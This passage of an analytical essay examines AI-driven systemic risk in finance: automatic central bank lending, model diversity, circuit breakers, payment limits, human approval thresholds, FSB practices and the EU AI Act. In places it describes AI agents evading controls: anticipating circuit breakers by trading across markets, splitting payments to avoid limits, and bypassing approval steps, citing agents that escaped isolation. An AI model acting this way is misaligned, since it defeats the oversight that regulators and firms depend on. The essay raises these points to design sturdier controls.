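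Automatic lending loosens the coupling between investors, because one investor's withdrawal does less harm to the rest, but it ties the central bank's money more closely to whatever triggers the loan. On 6 May 2010, some US shares briefly sold for a penny. A facility that reacted to such prices could lend billions before anyone noticed they were meaningless, much as MCAS pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX because of one faulty sensor. The central bank would also have little time to distinguish a bank that was short of cash from one that was bankrupt, and banks that counted on its help might hold less cash. Danielsson and Uthemann do not discuss these drawbacks.

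Automatic lending already exists in a limited form. If a euro area bank's account with its central bank is overdrawn at the end of the day, the central bank treats this as a request for an overnight loan, which the bank must back with collateral. An emergency facility could also lend automatically, but only against assets that staff had checked in advance, only after two independent triggers, and only up to a fixed amount until people approved more. That amount would have to cover withdrawals until they were ready to decide, which in an hour-long run might mean every withdrawal. The central bank would therefore have to lend more without further approval in a faster run.

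### Diversity and substitutes

Regulators can reduce interdependence by encouraging institutions to use different models, which protects against shared mistakes, or by arranging substitutes that can take over during an outage.

Suppose ten hospitals share a model that fails on one day in 200. If five of them switch to another model that fails equally often but independently, all ten fail together only about once in 40,000 days. The switch also doubles how often at least five fail, to about one day in 100. It is worthwhile if losing every emergency department in a city is much worse than losing half of them twice. But if half of each model's failures happen on days when the other also fails, all ten hospitals still fail together on one day in 400, which is only half as often as before the switch.

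Diversity also costs money, because someone has to test and maintain two models, and it may leave some hospitals with the less accurate one. No hospital has much reason to accept these drawbacks for the sake of the others. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest making AI providers bear some of the losses their products cause, which would give them a reason to prevent joint failures. Courts would first need clear rules on who is responsible for a harmful decision. If only the largest providers could afford this liability, institutions would have even fewer providers to choose from.

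In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, and cited a Ukrainian programme started in 2022 as a precedent. These arrangements are expensive because they require capacity that firms rarely use. A bank's substitute could also fail for the same reason the bank did, and Breeden said authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. A substitute also does not help if a model keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices, because nobody will know to switch.

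### Pauses and transaction limits

A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a sharp price movement, helped end the flash crash. Cecchetti and colleagues think authorities may need to apply circuit breakers to more markets and use them more often, possibly with the help of AI.

Seers (2026) reported that the Bank of England was considering market-wide switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Breeden's speech raised such stops only as a question that simulations could explore, along with whether trading agents could have built-in public policy objectives. The Bank is working on such simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had already rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see"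 approach.

A trading halt that depended on identifying faulty AI would probably come too late, since regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash. If price moves triggered the halt, it could begin before anyone knew the cause. The United States already has a rule of this kind, which halted share trading four times in March 2020.

A pause may also make matters worse if people anticipate it and rush to act first. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulators suspended it. Many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the next halt.

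Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI could anticipate circuit breakers and get around them by trading across several markets. They consider this fundamentally different from how earlier trading programs behaved, although the Chinese case suggests that people can defeat a circuit breaker too. AI could still make the problem worse. If a program predicted a halt in share trading, it could sell futures or foreign-listed shares instead, spreading the selling pressure to those markets. Halting all these markets together would prevent this, but firms that urgently needed cash would then be unable to sell in any of them.

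Limits on transaction size slow the movement of money but do not stop it. They inconvenience customers with legitimate reasons to make large payments, and an agent may be able to get around them by splitting a payment. If transfers above $100,000 required a delay, an agent could move $1 million in 11 smaller payments. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, but would not stop a run by many customers moving small amounts. If 100,000 customers' agents each moved $10,000 on the same morning, the bank would lose $1 billion in deposits without any customer reaching the limit.

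### Approval thresholds and manual practice

Under an approval threshold, a machine needs a person's approval before taking its most consequential actions. Requiring approval for every action would be safer in principle, but Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" for AI agents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should also depend on a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

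The FSB has moved towards stronger controls on AI agents. In 2024 it found that existing rules addressed many of the weaknesses associated with AI but that regulators might need to do more, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. In its final practices of 2026, it dropped a draft recommendation that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters because many controls on staff rely on human motives, such as fear of dismissal. The FSB allows for both views of AI risk. Its final report says that AI may "amplify existing risks and introduce new ones", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

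The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gave examples of controls on agents. One or two people would approve payments above a set value, and a person might have to carry out each payment an agent prepared. A kill switch could shut an agent down completely or return its work to people in stages.

Reviewing only payments above a set value saves a great deal of work but can miss large losses. Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day and an employee can check 100 of them carefully. Checking them all would take 100 employees, while checking only the largest 1% would take one. But if a fault adds $500 to each of the other 9,900 payments, the bank pays out an extra $4.95 million that day without any review. Also requiring review when the total paid is unusual might catch this fault.

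Reviewers can also come to approve everything, and the FSB's draft advised firms to look for this. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test whether security staff notice them. A bank could similarly plant errors in an agent's requests to test whether reviewers catch them.

An agent might also bypass the approval step, as OpenAI's agents bypassed their isolation. The draft therefore recommended giving each agent only the access its task requires, and using several layers of defence so that one failure does not expose everything. However, an agent with less access can do less useful work.

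Thresholds do not keep staff able to take over from AI, so institutions also need to practise working without it. This practice can harm the people they serve. At the detection rates in the MASAI breast screening trial, a clinic that screened 10,000 women a year and switched AI off one day in 20 would miss, on average, about 0.7 more cancers a year. It could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists read the scans alone first and then running the software. Even with practice, a smaller staff would not have time to do all the work that the software had been doing.

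The FSB's practices are voluntary and address individual firms. Better Markets, a US campaign group, called the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution" in its *Response to Consultation*. The draft did ask each firm to manage its dependence on suppliers, but a firm cannot easily see how many of its rivals use the same ones, so banks could all follow the 12 practices and still fail on the same day.

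### Dangerous models and fragile systems

The EU's AI Act and financial regulation define systemic risk differently. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The effects must be serious enough to matter across the EU and able to spread through products built on the models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including how many businesses use it. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against cyber attacks and report serious incidents.

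These duties apply to developers before any bank has to discover a fault, and they cover dangers outside finance, such as an agent that breaks into another company's systems. But the Act's definition of systemic risk can miss risks from less capable models. If 200 lenders buy the same specialised program for scoring loan applications, a fault could make all of them refuse the same borrowers. The definition doesn't cover this risk because the program is not a general-purpose model. The Act does treat credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and imposes other duties on it, including human oversight. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that current AI rules focus on protecting individuals and limiting firms' legal liability, so they may not do enough about systemic risk.

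Financial regulators look at how institutions depend on one another. International rules, for example, require more capital from banks that are large, closely connected to others, complex or hard to replace. A regulator who took the same approach to AI could notice that the 200 lenders shared a program, even a very simple one, but only if someone had recorded which program each lender used.

This approach can miss dangers inside the model itself. The FSB notes in its final report, quoted by PYMNTS, that an agent's abilities can change when it gains access to new tools or receives new instructions. Such changes don't alter the bank's balance sheet or its links to other banks. Financial regulation also doesn't cover AI itself, although EU rules on digital resilience let financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical.

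Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under the AI Act, while banks report major technology failures to their financial supervisors. Unless these authorities compare their reports, a single fault in a widely used model could look like several unrelated problems.
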